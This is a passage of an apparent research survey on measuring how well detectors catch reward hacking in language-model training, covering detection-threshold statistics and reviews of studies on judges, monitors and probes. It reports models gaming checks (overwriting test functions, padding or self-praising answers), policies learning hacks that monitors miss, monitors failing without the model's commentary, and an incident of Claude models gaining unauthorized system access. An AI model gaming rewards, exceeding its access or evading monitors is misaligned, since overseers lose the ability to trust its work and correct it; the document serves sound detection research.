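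More outputs can lower the detection limit only so far, because clean policies from different training runs won't all have a true alarm rate of 5%. If their true rates vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the researcher must set the threshold at about 6.6% so that only 5% of clean policies are flagged. Policies with the 1% flaw, whose rates average 5.75% and vary by the same amount, would then be flagged only 19% of the time, even with unlimited outputs. By Currie's formula, reliable detection requires the alarm rate to rise by 3.29 points. Each point of severity adds 0.75 points to the alarm rate, so the detection limit is a flaw in about 4.4% of outputs. Lowering this limit requires a detector whose alarm rate varies less between clean policies.

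### How many policies are enough?

The sample size is therefore the number of trained policies, because the aim is to predict how the detector will do on the next one. Ten thousand transcripts from one policy show precisely how the detector does on that policy, but give little evidence about others. The Department of Defense illustrates the mistake of treating repeated measurements as new samples with a barrel of red and green apples. If five inspectors agree that one apple is red, they know no more about the share of red apples in the barrel than the first inspector did. Its handbook objects to testing a crack detector by repeatedly inspecting the same few specimens for the same reason.

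Small numbers of policies leave a lot of room for misses. If a detector misses none of n policies, the highest miss rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 10 policies this is 26%. It is 14% for 20 policies and just under 10% for 29.

That last figure is the basis of a rule in aerospace. NASA requires inspectors of critical metal parts in crewed spacecraft to show, with 95% confidence, that they detect at least 90% of cracks of a given size. Koshti and colleagues describe two accepted ways to meet this 90/95 rule. In one, the inspector examines at least 29 specimens with cracks of the required size. Finding 29 out of 29 is enough, because an inspector who detects only 90% of such cracks would find all 29 just 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹). The other way is to fit a curve to results from 40 to 60 cracks of different sizes and find the size at which the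 90/95 standard holds.

The one-size test is simple but hard to pass. A detector that truly catches 95% of flawed policies has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. If the researcher decides beforehand to allow one miss, the test needs 46 policies. Either version covers only one severity. The industrial test standard ASTM E2862 cautions that finding flaws of one size with a given probability doesn't guarantee finding a larger one.

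To estimate the curve, the Department of Defense handbook sets a minimum of 60 flawed sites if the detector gives only a yes or no, and 40 if it gives a score. It adds that 120 would make the estimate much more precise. The worked example has 100 policies, but it still does not demonstrate 90/95 detection at any of its five severity levels. The estimated 90% point was 15.2%, but the severity at which the researcher can be 95% confident of 90% detection is about 26%, which is above the highest level tested. The 26% figure comes from the likelihood-ratio method, the handbook's preferred method for yes-or-no results.

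Training a hundred policies would take about 4,900 GPU-hours, based on the SimHack run with a 4-billion-parameter model. Checkpoints from a few runs can't replace them because they are correlated. But each policy provides more information when the detector returns a usable score rather than only a verdict, so the handbook calls for fewer specimens in that case.

### Where to place the doses

Policies that the detector always flags, or flags no more often than controls, do little to locate the threshold. The Department of Defense warns that tests tend to contain too many large flaws, because small ones are hard to make. Graded judges can cause the same problem, since a strong bias reliably produces a severe flaw but a weak one may produce none.

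The choice of levels should depend on which threshold matters. Engineers used to space crack sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts most of them at the small end. The handbook now recommends even spacing on the ordinary scale if the aim is to find the 90% point. The levels in the worked example, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20%, are roughly logarithmic. If the curve stayed the same, using 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20% instead would shrink the standard error of the 90% point (on a log scale) by about 18%, as much as training 150 policies instead of 100. But it would increase the standard error of the 50% point by about 23% and leave no data on the mildest flaws.

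Wichmann and Hill simulated seven ways to place six levels and found that, for some of them, 120 trials were too few to estimate thresholds and slopes reliably. Their observers had a 50% chance of guessing right, so each trial carried less information than one in a test with a 5% floor. The result is still a reason not to trust a slope estimated from a handful of policies per level.

A few pilot runs at widely spaced doses show where severity begins to rise and roughly where the detector starts to respond. Most of the main runs can then use doses in that range, with some at a much higher dose to check the ceiling.

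### When the curve is not monotone

Detection may fall again at higher severities, and the most obvious explanation is chance. With 20 policies per level, a gap as large as 16 versus 13 flagged would arise about half the time even if the true detection rates were equal. A gap as large as 18 versus 11 would arise only about 3% of the time, although that figure is too low if the researcher picked out the biggest drop after seeing the data.

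Mixing different flaws can also make the curve fall. If mild policies mostly use a trick that the detector catches and severe ones mostly use one that it misses, the combined curve falls, even though the curve for each trick may rise or stay flat. The Department of Defense handbook describes a case where inspectors pooled results from four engine disks and got an average curve that described none of them. Fitting a separate curve for each trick avoids this problem, if there are enough policies.

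If the fall is real, the threshold needs a new definition, because the curve can cross the same level more than once. Ameis, Hagemann and Möllenhoff (2026), in *Estimating effect thresholds and beyond*, use the smallest dose at which the lower edge of a confidence band rises above a set level. This always gives a single answer, and it suits toxicology, where the first harmful dose matters most, but it overrates a detector whose detection rate later falls. If detection reaches 90% at a severity of 5% and then falls to 60% at 20%, a report that gave only the 5% threshold would wrongly suggest that severe flaws are rarely missed.

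A better guide is the Department of Defense's aim for crack inspection, which is to determine the largest crack the system can miss rather than the smallest it can find. For a detector with a falling curve, the researcher should report the range of severities over which detection stays above 90% and the highest tested severity at which it does not. The researcher shouldn't fit an S-shaped curve to these results, because it would smooth away the dangerous dip.

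### Why one overall miss rate needs another assumption

It is tempting to boil the curve down to a single miss rate. That requires knowing how common each severity is, which the curve doesn't contain:

overall miss rate = sum over severities of (share of flawed policies at that severity × miss rate at that severity)

In the worked example, the miss rates were 90, 80, 50, 20 and 5%, from the mildest flaws to the most severe. The same detector's overall miss rate depends on how common each severity is. If the five severities are equally common, it is 49%. If their shares are 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5%, with mild flaws the most common, it is 70%. With the shares reversed, it is 28%.

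Nobody knows the real shares for language models, and past alarms are a poor guide to them. NASA had a similar problem when it considered dropping some inspections. A database of 33,630 bolt-hole inspections contained six crack-like finds, which puts the rate of such finds below about 3.5 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. But that rate leaves out flaws that inspectors can't detect. A developer who relied on past alarms would likewise undercount flaws, especially the mildest ones, which the detector misses most often.

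The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how common defects are. In a Department of Defense example, 0.3% of parts are defective, and a test is right 90% of the time on both defective and sound parts. Out of 10,000 parts, it flags 1,024, of which only 27 are defective.

A table of miss rates by severity, with the false-alarm rate and the number of policies at each level, avoids the need to guess how common mild and severe flaws are. Readers with their own estimate can use the table to calculate the overall miss rate for their case.

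## What have detectors caught and missed so far?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a set of policies against judges weakened by degrees and then fitted a detection curve to the results. In tests, detectors have caught most of the blatant hacks and missed many of the subtler ones. But nearly all of these results come from experiments that varied something other than the severity of the judge's flaw.

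### Graded judges without a detector

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, carried out the first half of the chain. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could compute exactly which features of a request had decided the outcome and score each explanation against them. They then weakened this judge in seven ways and measured the true score of every trained policy.

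One of the seven was noise in how the judge read the features that an explanation cited. The starting policy had a true score of 0.73 out of 1, and the two controls reached 0.84 and 0.91. Policies trained with 5, 15 and 30% noise ended at 0.82, 0.68 and 0.64. Another judge rewarded explanations for citing enough features to settle the decision but didn't penalize irrelevant ones. In one run, the policy learned to pad its explanations, and the judge scored it 0.94 while its true score fell to 0.67.

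The study's only detector tests the judge before any training, measuring how often the weakened judge prefers the worse of two sample explanations. The judge that encouraged padding did so 21% of the time, and the judge with 5% noise did so 4% of the time. The test predicted fairly well what kind of failure would follow, but not how large it would be. The policy trained against the padding judge lost 0.22 points in the original setup, but only 0.02 to 0.10 points in ten runs on a second setup.

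The published figures can be used to test a simple detector that flags any policy citing more than six features on average at the end of training. In the original setup, it would have flagged all three policies that learned padding and none of the other twelve. But it would have missed three policies trained with 15 or 30% noise, whose true scores of 0.64 to 0.68 were about as low as those of the padding policies. The cut-off was also chosen after seeing the results, so this test may overstate how well the detector would work on new policies.

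### Why a detector needs outside information

The test of the judge works because the researchers already have the right answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a detector needs some information of this kind. They consider a judge that accepts every good answer and some bad ones, and a detector that sees the complete training record, including the questions, answers, verdicts and the policy's parameters.

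Their proof compares a case where every answer the judge accepts is good with a case where some are bad. The judge gives the same verdicts in both cases, so training produces the same records with the same probabilities. A detector that uses only those records must raise the alarm equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

A language model used as a detector can avoid this limit because it learned a good deal about medicine, mathematics or programming in its own training, so it can recognise a bad answer that the judge accepted. For the same reason, a detector that works on medical advice may fail on a subject it learned less about.

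### Finding the step at which hacking began

Wang and colleagues tested eight detectors on the logs of their six hacked CHERRL runs and compared each detector's estimated onset with the reference onset. Two detectors were versions of the log-reading agent built for this task, which can search the log, run calculations and keep track of hypotheses. Four were general coding agents, each using Claude Code with a different language model. These six saw the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics.

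The last two detectors were monitors that read the policy's reasoning and answers. They were given three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and one also received the scores. The table gives each detector's error in steps, with a minus sign if its estimate was too early. H stands for HealthBench and V for VerInstruct. The reference onset is in brackets.

| Detector | H tone (68) | H lexical (91) | V lexical (116) | V format (301) | H self-praise (460) | V self-praise (478) | Total |
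|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log agent, Qwen3.5-plus | +7 | −5 | +16 | +82 | −6 | +4 | 120 |
| Log agent, Qwen3.5-397B | +15 | −15 | +41 | +84 | −1 | +11 | 167 |
| Coding agent, Qwen3.5-plus | +23 | +5 | +104 | +40 | +14 | +12 | 198 |
| Coding agent, Claude Sonnet | 0 | +2 | +102 | +136 | −14 | −15 | 269 |
| Coding agent, Claude Opus | +22 | +19 | +35 | −180 | −10 | −8 | 274 |
| Coding agent, Claude Haiku | +33 | +9 | +34 | +30 | −302 | +12 | 420 |
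| Reasoning monitor | missed | missed | +53 | −18 | missed | −146 | 217 |
| Reasoning monitor with scores | missed | missed | +74 | −38 | missed | −188 | 300 |

The agents clearly did better than guessing. Naming the same step for all six runs would give a total error of at least 964 steps. The monitors are less impressive, even on the three runs where they raised an alarm. Their total errors on those runs were 217 and 300 steps, while naming step 301 every time would give 362.

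The log-reading agents' largest errors, on the format run, are also less serious than they appear. The format feature spread so gradually that its reference onset ranges from step 301 to step 443, depending on the thresholds, and both agents' estimates fall within that range. Counting only the distance outside the range reduces the better agent's total error from 120 steps to 11.

The log-reading agent and one of the coding agents used the same language model, Qwen3.5-plus, so the 78-step difference between them should reflect how the agents work. But the log-reading agent was 88 steps closer on the run with the lexical bias on VerInstruct, which is more than the whole difference, and it was 42 steps further off on the format run. With only six runs, this is weak evidence that its specialised design helps.

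The monitors' three misses were all on medical questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that such monitors fail because they judge each step in isolation. An invitation to "feel free" to ask more questions looks harmless in a single answer. It becomes suspicious only when nearly all the later answers have one and the early answers did not. The monitors also used only about 100,000 tokens per run, compared with 1.7 million for the log-reading agent. A monitor that read more answers, or compared early answers with late ones, might have missed fewer runs.

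In repeated trials on four of the runs, the estimated onset had a standard deviation of about 164 steps for the plain monitor, 8 for the log-reading agent and 7 for the coding agent with Claude Opus. Although the Opus agent's estimates were about as consistent as the log-reading agent's, its total error was more than twice as large.

### What the six runs leave out

All six logs in the comparison came from runs with hacking, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. Wang and colleagues did have runs without hacking, since hacking never appeared in two of their eight biased settings and they had also trained policies on the clean judge.

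The agents' explanations suggest that false alarms could be a problem. On the HealthBench run with the self-praise bias, the agent with Claude Haiku blamed growing answer length and dated the onset to step 158, about 300 steps before self-praise took hold. On the same run, one log-reading agent dated the onset to within one step but blamed a formatting template. Answers often change in length and layout during ordinary training, so an agent that treats such changes as hacking might also flag a policy that isn't hacking.

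The agents also read the whole log before they dated the onset, so an error of four steps doesn't mean that an agent would have flagged the hacking four steps after it began, when only a few answers showed the trick. Researchers could test this by cutting each log off at successive steps and checking whether the agent flags the shortened version. This would give the probability of detection at each severity.

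Wang and colleagues tested the log-reading agent with very few tool calls, which gives some idea of how much evidence it needs. The agent tended to date the onset near the end of the run, when the trick was everywhere. On the format run, it mostly raised no alarm.

Every log in the comparison came from training with a bonus of α = 0.5. A smaller bonus could make hacking harder to notice in the scores, but it might matter little to an agent that relies mainly on the wording of the answers. Wang and colleagues already had logs from four more training runs, with α at 0.3 or 1.0. Running the log-reading agent once on each of those logs would have cost about 20 cents in total, based on their reported cost of about five cents per run.

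### How much incentive does it take to fool a judge?

Experiments from 2025 with the word game Codenames varied the incentive to hack instead of the severity of a finished flaw. The policy, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, received six good words and four bad ones and gave a clue. A fixed program then guessed words in order of similarity to the clue until it reached a bad one. The true score was the number of good words guessed by then.

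The judges were short programs that estimated this score. A negligent judge ignored two of the four bad words, and a biased judge halved the similarity between the clue and two of them. Both therefore overrated some clues. The researchers tried three methods of oversight:

- In direct judging, the judge estimated the score on its own.
- In consultancy, the policy listed the words it was aiming at, and the judge checked whether the clue would lead to them.
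- With critiques, a second model claimed that certain bad words would come up before the target words, and the judge checked only those claims. This resembles a single round of the debate that helped the weakened judge of Kenton and colleagues.

The researchers also gave the policy extra reward when the flawed judge scored it higher than a reference judge without the flaw did. The table shows the true score without this incentive and with it at strength 0.75, with one training run per setting. The policy scored 3.29 with direct judging and a flawless judge.

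| Flaw | Method | No incentive | Incentive of 0.75 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent | Direct judging | 2.78 | 1.73 | 1.05 |
| Negligent | Consultancy | 2.70 | 2.35 | 0.35 |
| Negligent | Critiques | 2.95 | 2.87 | 0.08 |
| Biased | Direct judging | 2.69 | 1.46 | 1.23 |
| Biased | Consultancy | 2.76 | 2.38 | 0.38 |
| Biased | Critiques | 2.60 | 2.40 | 0.20 |

The three methods look about equally good without the incentive and differ clearly with it, but the negligent judge's scores hardly change. With direct judging, its estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00 while the true score dropped by more than a point.

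Methods can be compared by how strong an incentive it takes to produce hacking, and a higher threshold is better because the policy is harder to push into fooling the judge. If a loss of 0.3 points counts as hacking, direct judging was well past the threshold at a strength of 0.375, where it lost about 0.65 points, even though the judge in that test ignored just one bad word. Consultancy with the more negligent judge needed a strength of up to 0.75 to lose 0.3 points, and critiques had not lost that much even at 0.75.

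These thresholds depend on how the policy looks for clues. When the researchers replaced the trained model with a search that picked the best of eight random clues, consultancy with a negligent judge lost 1.07 points and direct judging lost 1.04, so consultancy no longer had an advantage. Critiques still lost nothing. The method also needs a reference judge to calculate the incentive, so researchers can use it only on tasks where they can already tell good answers from bad ones.

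### The same hacks with less to read

A detector's miss rate can also change while the flaw stays the same. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,632 transcripts in which three leading models cheated on computer tasks, and 2,352 transcripts of legitimate solutions. The models typically cheated by writing a program that passed the tests without doing the task. GPT-5.4 rated how suspicious each transcript was.

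The researchers made two more versions of every hack. In one, they rewrote the model's commentary to remove any mention of cheating. In the other, they deleted the commentary and left only the commands and their results. The AUC measures how well the ratings separate hacks from legitimate solutions.

| What the monitor reads | AUC | Detected at 5% false alarms | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.97 | 82% | 18% |
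| Commentary that doesn't mention cheating | 0.95 | 62% | 38% |
| No commentary | 0.92 | 44% | 56% |

The AUC barely changes even though the miss rate triples, because AUC averages over all alarm thresholds, including ones that would flag a third of honest work. At a false-alarm rate that a developer could tolerate, the monitor depends heavily on the model's own account of what it is doing.

The legitimate transcripts had the same average rating, 0.1777, in all three comparisons, so the researchers seem to have removed the commentary only from the hacks. Legitimate transcripts might also look more or less suspicious without commentary. A model that never comments would omit it from both kinds of transcript, so the monitor's detection rate for such a model could be higher or lower than 44%.

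The researchers had also instructed the models to look for ways around the tests, which may have made their commentary unusually frank. *AuditBench* (2026) describes a set of models with planted behaviours for testing auditing tools. It states that models that freely confess are trivial to detect and poorly represent concealed misalignment. The 82% may therefore be too optimistic for a policy that learned its hacks in training and has no reason to mention them.

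### Measuring effort instead of reading the reasoning

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built TRACE, a detector for policies whose reasoning looks innocent. It is based on the idea that a hack usually takes less work than the task. TRACE cuts off the policy's reasoning at several points, forces the policy to answer at each one, and records the reward each answer earns. It then plots reward against the share of the reasoning used and computes the area under the curve.

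Suppose an honest policy can answer a problem only after 80% of its reasoning. Its reward is 0 up to that point and 1 afterwards, so the area is 0.2. A policy that copies a leaked answer may earn the reward after 10% of its reasoning, which gives an area of 0.9, even if the rest of the text looks like careful work. The detector flags an answer if its area is larger than the policy's average before training.

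In the two most realistic tests, only part of the training data had a loophole. In one, about 25% of the mathematics problems came with the right answer disguised as a problem number. In the other, the judge accepted any negative number on 50% of the problems. The effort detector quickly reached an F1 score above 0.8 in both, but a language model that read the reasoning scored lower.

F1 combines misses and false alarms into a single number:

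F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

An F1 score alone isn't enough to work out either error rate. With 100 hacks and 100 honest answers, a detector gets an F1 of 0.8 if it catches 80 hacks with 20 false alarms, if it catches 67 with none, or if it catches all 100 with 50 false alarms. Using the initial policy's average as the alarm threshold doesn't determine the error rates either, because an average doesn't show how many honest answers lie above it.

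The 25% and 50% shares belong to different loopholes, one in the questions and one in the judge, so they are not two levels of the same one. The paper does have a graded series in an appendix, where Wang, Joshi and colleagues replaced a leaked answer such as 12 with a short calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3, and made the calculation longer in steps. Policies took longer to learn the harder versions, but all of them ended up with nearly full reward.

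The monitor that read the reasoning caught the policies that used the harder hints but largely missed those that used the simplest ones. A policy has to write out a calculation to use a harder hint, but it can copy the number from a simple one without comment. The effort detector should do worse on the harder hints, because a hack that takes more work looks more like honest reasoning. The paper gives no results for that detector on these hints.

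### A score that rises with the dose

The activation probe of Wilhelm and colleagues comes closest to a detector tested over a series of doses, although the dose was the share of hacking examples in the training text and the study used no weak judge. The researchers did not use the mixed models to fit the probe. On those models, its average score rose with the share of hacking text, almost without exception for Falcon and Llama, but levelled off at the higher shares for Qwen.

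A rising average doesn't show how many hacks the probe would catch at a fixed false-alarm rate. The researchers instead report F1, using GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers as the reference. As the share of hacking text increased from 5% to 100%, F1 rose from 0.76 to 0.96 for Llama but fell from 0.90 to 0.78 for Qwen.

F1 depends on how common hacks are, so the rise for Llama could occur even if the probe were equally sensitive at every dose. For example, a detector that catches 80% of hacks and flags 10% of honest answers has an F1 of 0.43 if 5% of answers are hacks and 0.84 if half are. The fall for Qwen is harder to explain this way, and may mean that the probe and GPT-4o disagreed more about the models with the most hacking text.

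### What pooled scores hide

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) brought eleven public collections of reward hacking into one format. They tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 cases from six of the collections. Each model read a prompt and a response and gave the probability that the response was a hack. A probability of 50% or more counted as an alarm.

Two of the collections consist of long transcripts of agents using tools. For the five models that completed every test, the table compares accuracy on these two with accuracy on the other four.

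| Detector | All cases | Tool-use transcripts | Other cases | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93.4% | 82.5% | 95.9% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 93.1% | 80.2% | 96.1% | 3.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9% | 81.2% | 91.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.1% | 76.2% | 88.3% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 75.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% | 35.3% |

The pooled figures mostly reflect the easier collections, which supply about four fifths of the cases. If tool-use transcripts made up four fifths, Qwen's overall accuracy would be about 83%. The four stronger detectors also caught a smaller share of the hacks in the tool-use transcripts, by 25 to 28 percentage points. GPT-5 Nano, the worst detector overall, was the most accurate on those transcripts, by half a point. A developer who wanted to monitor agents would learn little from the pooled ranking.

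Quan and colleagues warn that tool use may not be the cause of the gap, because the collections also differ in length, task, kind of hack and labelling. The kind of hack seems to matter. The four stronger detectors were 98 to 100% accurate on responses in which a model had altered the code that computed its reward, but only 54 to 72% accurate on manipulation of the test environment, though that category has at most 43 cases.

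GPT-5 Nano had a false-alarm rate of 35%, partly because every model had the same alarm threshold. Its ratings were higher for all kinds of responses, including honest ones.

GPT-5 Nano differs from the others in both sensitivity and criterion (its threshold for raising an alarm). If about half the cases are hacks, GPT-5 Nano caught roughly 86% of them and Gemini 89%, so the two look almost equal on miss rates alone. Raising GPT-5 Nano's threshold until only 5% of honest responses set off an alarm would cut its detection rate to roughly 40%, assuming its ratings follow the bell-shaped curves of signal detection theory.

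Changing what the detector reads had no consistent effect. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts raised the AUC of a small Qwen detector from 0.78 to 0.85 but lowered that of the stronger Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.98 to 0.95. The stronger model's result agrees with *Terminal Wrench*, where detectors missed more when given less commentary. The long reasoning may have distracted or persuaded the smaller model.

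### Points, slopes and neither

Plotting a point on a detection curve requires a detection rate, a false-alarm rate and a severity. Estimating the curve's slope requires results for the same detector at two or more severities. The table shows which of these each experiment provides.

| Experiment | What varied | Contribution to a detection curve |
|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | What the monitor could read | Three detection rates at 5% false alarms, without a measured severity |
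| Quan and colleagues | Detector, collection and kind of hack | One point per detector, for an unknown mix of severities |
| Wilhelm and colleagues | Share of hacking text | A slope for the average score, but not for the detection rate |
| Codenames experiments | Incentive to hack | A slope for methods of oversight, but none for a detector |
| Wang, Joshi and colleagues | Loophole and difficulty of the hint | Neither for the effort detector; a rough slope for the reasoning monitor, against the difficulty of the hack |
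| Wang and colleagues | Kind of bias | Neither, since the errors are in steps and there are no controls |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Weakness of the judge | Neither, but a measured severity for each weakness |

Biddulph and Carroll plot detection against hacking rate, which gives a true slope, but their points are checkpoints from a few runs. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no labels leave out severity and call for graded labels. None of the experiments in the table tested a detector on a policy that had lost a single category of knowledge, the kind of loss that doesn't show up in overall accuracy figures.

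Benchmark auditing, a related field, shows that researchers can report detection by effect size. These audits check whether a model does better on a benchmark's public questions than it should, perhaps because it saw them in training. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for whole datasets for not stating how much contamination they could have detected.

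*CleanScore* (2026) reports detection rates from 4,000 simulated audits per setting. With 200 questions, its main test detects a planted advantage of ten percentage points in at least 95% of audits, and on GSM8K it detects a five-point advantage about half the time. A stricter rule, which allows for some error in the comparison questions, leads to a false claim in at most 0.4% of audits, but it detects the ten-point advantage in only 5% of GSM8K audits.

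## Do thresholds from planted flaws hold for flaws nobody planted?

A threshold measured on planted flaws should hold for natural ones only if the detector responds to both kinds in the same way and was not used in training. Nobody appears to have directly compared detection curves for the two kinds. Indirect evidence suggests that a detector's failures on planted flaws are more likely to carry over to natural ones than its successes are.

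### The case for planting flaws

Nobody has a complete list of natural flaws, so nobody can calculate what share of them a detector misses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows the difficulty. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which one of its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The scan overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

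Success in four out of four tests is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53% at 95% confidence. The same outside partner built all four tests, so they are hardly independent. A researcher can calculate the miss rate directly using policies trained against weakened judges.

Thresholds may also transfer because a flaw learned by trial and error should resemble a natural flaw more than scripted behaviour does. Scripted behaviour can be a poor substitute for natural behaviour. The lie detector of Hollinsworth and colleagues did far better on instructed lies than on spontaneous ones, so a threshold measured on instructed lies would not have held for spontaneous ones.

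It's less clear how natural the learned flaws are. Lyu and colleagues had to build the tricks into their policy's behavior before training could reinforce them, so those flaws were partly planted too. But some policies find a loophole without this step, and researchers can use those for the test instead.

The argument from failure is the most convincing of the three. If a detector misses a trick that appears in nearly every answer, there is little reason to expect it to catch a rarer trick of the same kind. The reasoning monitors in the CHERRL experiment failed in this way on three of six runs. Such a failure counts against a detector only if it was supposed to catch that kind of flaw, since a probe for lies can miss a formatting trick and still be good at detecting lies. Success is harder to interpret, because the planted flaw may have been easy to catch.

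### When the detector takes part in training

Developers can also use a detector during training, by taking away reward whenever it flags an answer, which changes what its error rate means. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports experiments that trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems, with ten runs per setting. The model could earn full reward by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Without a detector, it learned to do this in every run, although nobody had shown it examples or prompted it to cheat.

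The researchers tried two kinds of real detector, a probe on the policy's activations and a large language model that read its answers. They set both to a false-alarm rate of 5% on a validation set. For comparison, they simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the answers' gold labels (hack or no hack), so that 90, 70 or 50% of the verdicts were correct. The simulated detectors' errors have no pattern that a policy could learn.

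Wong and colleagues explain the results for the simulated detectors by what each strategy earns. With 90% accuracy, a hack earns 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking broke out. The published figures follow if every program compiles and each flag costs 3 points:

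hacking: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

trying: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The last term in the second line is the cost of false alarms. Extending the same sums to the other two detectors gives:

| Accuracy of simulated detector | Hacking earns | Trying earns |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 |

Honest work earns more reward than hacking only if the detector's accuracy is above 1 − s/2, where s is the share of problems that the policy can solve. If s is 35%, the break-even accuracy is 82.5%. The untrained policy solved 20% of the standard problems and 49% of an easier set, so the break-even accuracies would be 90% and about 76%, respectively. Policies did hack less often on the easier problems, where only 60% of runs ended in hacking even without a detector.

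So hacking still earns more reward than honest work under a 70% detector with random errors. No real detector did better than this one, although that should have been easy. The simulated detectors at 70% and 90% suppressed hacking, and preserved what the policy learned about programming, at least as well as real detectors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. Most runs with a real detector still ended in hacking.

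The reason is that a real detector's errors follow patterns. Its accuracy before training is an average over many hacks, including some it nearly always catches and some it nearly always misses. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, an honest attempt earns 1.40, so hacking earns more once the detector catches fewer than 70% of the hacks the policy writes. A detector with random errors catches 90% of them whatever the policy does. The policies trained against real detectors learned to hack in ways those detectors missed.

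Accuracy on a fixed set of answers was a poor guide to what happened in training. Four language models did about equally well on such a set, but the policy trained with one of them as the detector solved 19.4% of new problems, while the policy trained with another solved 12.7%. In a separate task, where the policy wrote short biographies and could gain reward by making up facts, the probe caught 68% of the hacks in the data used to fit it but only about 30% of those that emerged in training. Either the new hacks were unlike the old ones or training had moved the policy away from what the probe could recognise, and the two figures aren't enough to tell which.

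A detection curve measured on policies that were never trained against the detector therefore may not hold for policies that were. Keeping one detector out of training and using it only for testing helps less than it should. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the language model used as the detector fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues found that the accuracy of three other models, which had played no part in training, fell by 30 to 34%. The 95% intervals for those three declines are wide, spanning 12 to 51% overall, but all exclude zero. Language models share many of their errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models, used together as judges, amount to only about two independent votes.

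A researcher can still measure a second curve on policies trained with the detector in the reward, and report both. The gap between them would show how much of the detector's performance depends on its being kept out of training.

### A faulty judge that nobody weakened

Planted errors in a judge may also differ from the errors judges already have. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems. Each problem comes with about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them, though nobody planted these errors. These programs pass every time because the tests that would expose them don't exist.

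Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 of the problems, with five 400-step runs per version. One version was rewarded for programs that passed the original tests, and the other for programs that passed a much larger set, about 105 tests per problem, from an extended edition of MBPP. Everything else was the same. Zhang preregistered the main analyses before the data existed and decided in advance that a loss of less than 1.5 points on new problems would count as no meaningful harm.

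The original tests inflated the reward in training by 8.37 points. On new problems scored with the larger set of tests, the policies trained on the original tests were only 0.20 points behind the other group, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. Two more small models from other families also stayed within the margin.

Planted errors have done far more damage than unplanted ones. The trigger words that Egashira and colleagues planted in a judge of arithmetic lowered the score of a model of similar size by 21 to 85 points. The tasks differ, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

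A better explanation is that Zhang's policies had no trick to learn. Each gap in the tests is specific to one problem, so a wrong program that passes there doesn't help on the next problem. In Yue and Vance's experiment, too, errors without a pattern hardly carried over to new questions. A correct program also earns the same reward as a wrong one that passes, so training doesn't push the policy away from correct programs. The share of wrongly rewarded programs was at its long-run level from the first steps, and doubling the length of training didn't raise it. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. Zhang cautiously concludes that training selected errors the models already made and taught them no new way to exploit the tests.

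Before training, Zhang also sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count predicted well which problems would produce wrongful rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but it could not have predicted how little harm the judge's errors would do.

This affects how a threshold from planted flaws should be stated. Suppose a researcher measures severity as the gap between judged and true score and finds that a detector catches most policies with a gap of 8 points. Zhang's policies have a gap of about that size in training, but the judge overscored them by a similar amount before training, so a detector would be right to pass them as sound. Subtracting the gap measured before training, as Wahi suggests, would remove most of the problem, and so would measuring severity as the loss of true accuracy.

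Even the true score was hard to establish because, unlike a researcher who plants errors, Zhang did not know in advance where they were. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs from the main model that had earned a reward but failed the larger set of tests. Only 48% contained real bugs, and the rest failed because of faults in the tests. For the other two models, the share with real bugs was 45% and 63%. If Zhang had used the larger set of tests as a gold label without this audit, about half of the apparent errors would have been false.

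The study covers only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short problems, so it doesn't show that natural errors are harmless in general. The survey by Gupta and Joshi includes several cases in which training went badly even though nobody had weakened the judge. One language-model judge favored stock opening phrases, and the policy ended up answering with little more than "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Plesner and colleagues found that the policy's best score was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge.

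These cases resemble the planted trigger words, because the policy could produce the same rewarded feature on any question. A threshold measured with planted triggers therefore has a fair chance of holding for natural faults of this kind. With scattered gaps in an answer key or a test suite, the policy may have no flaw to detect.

### Judges and detectors that change with the policy

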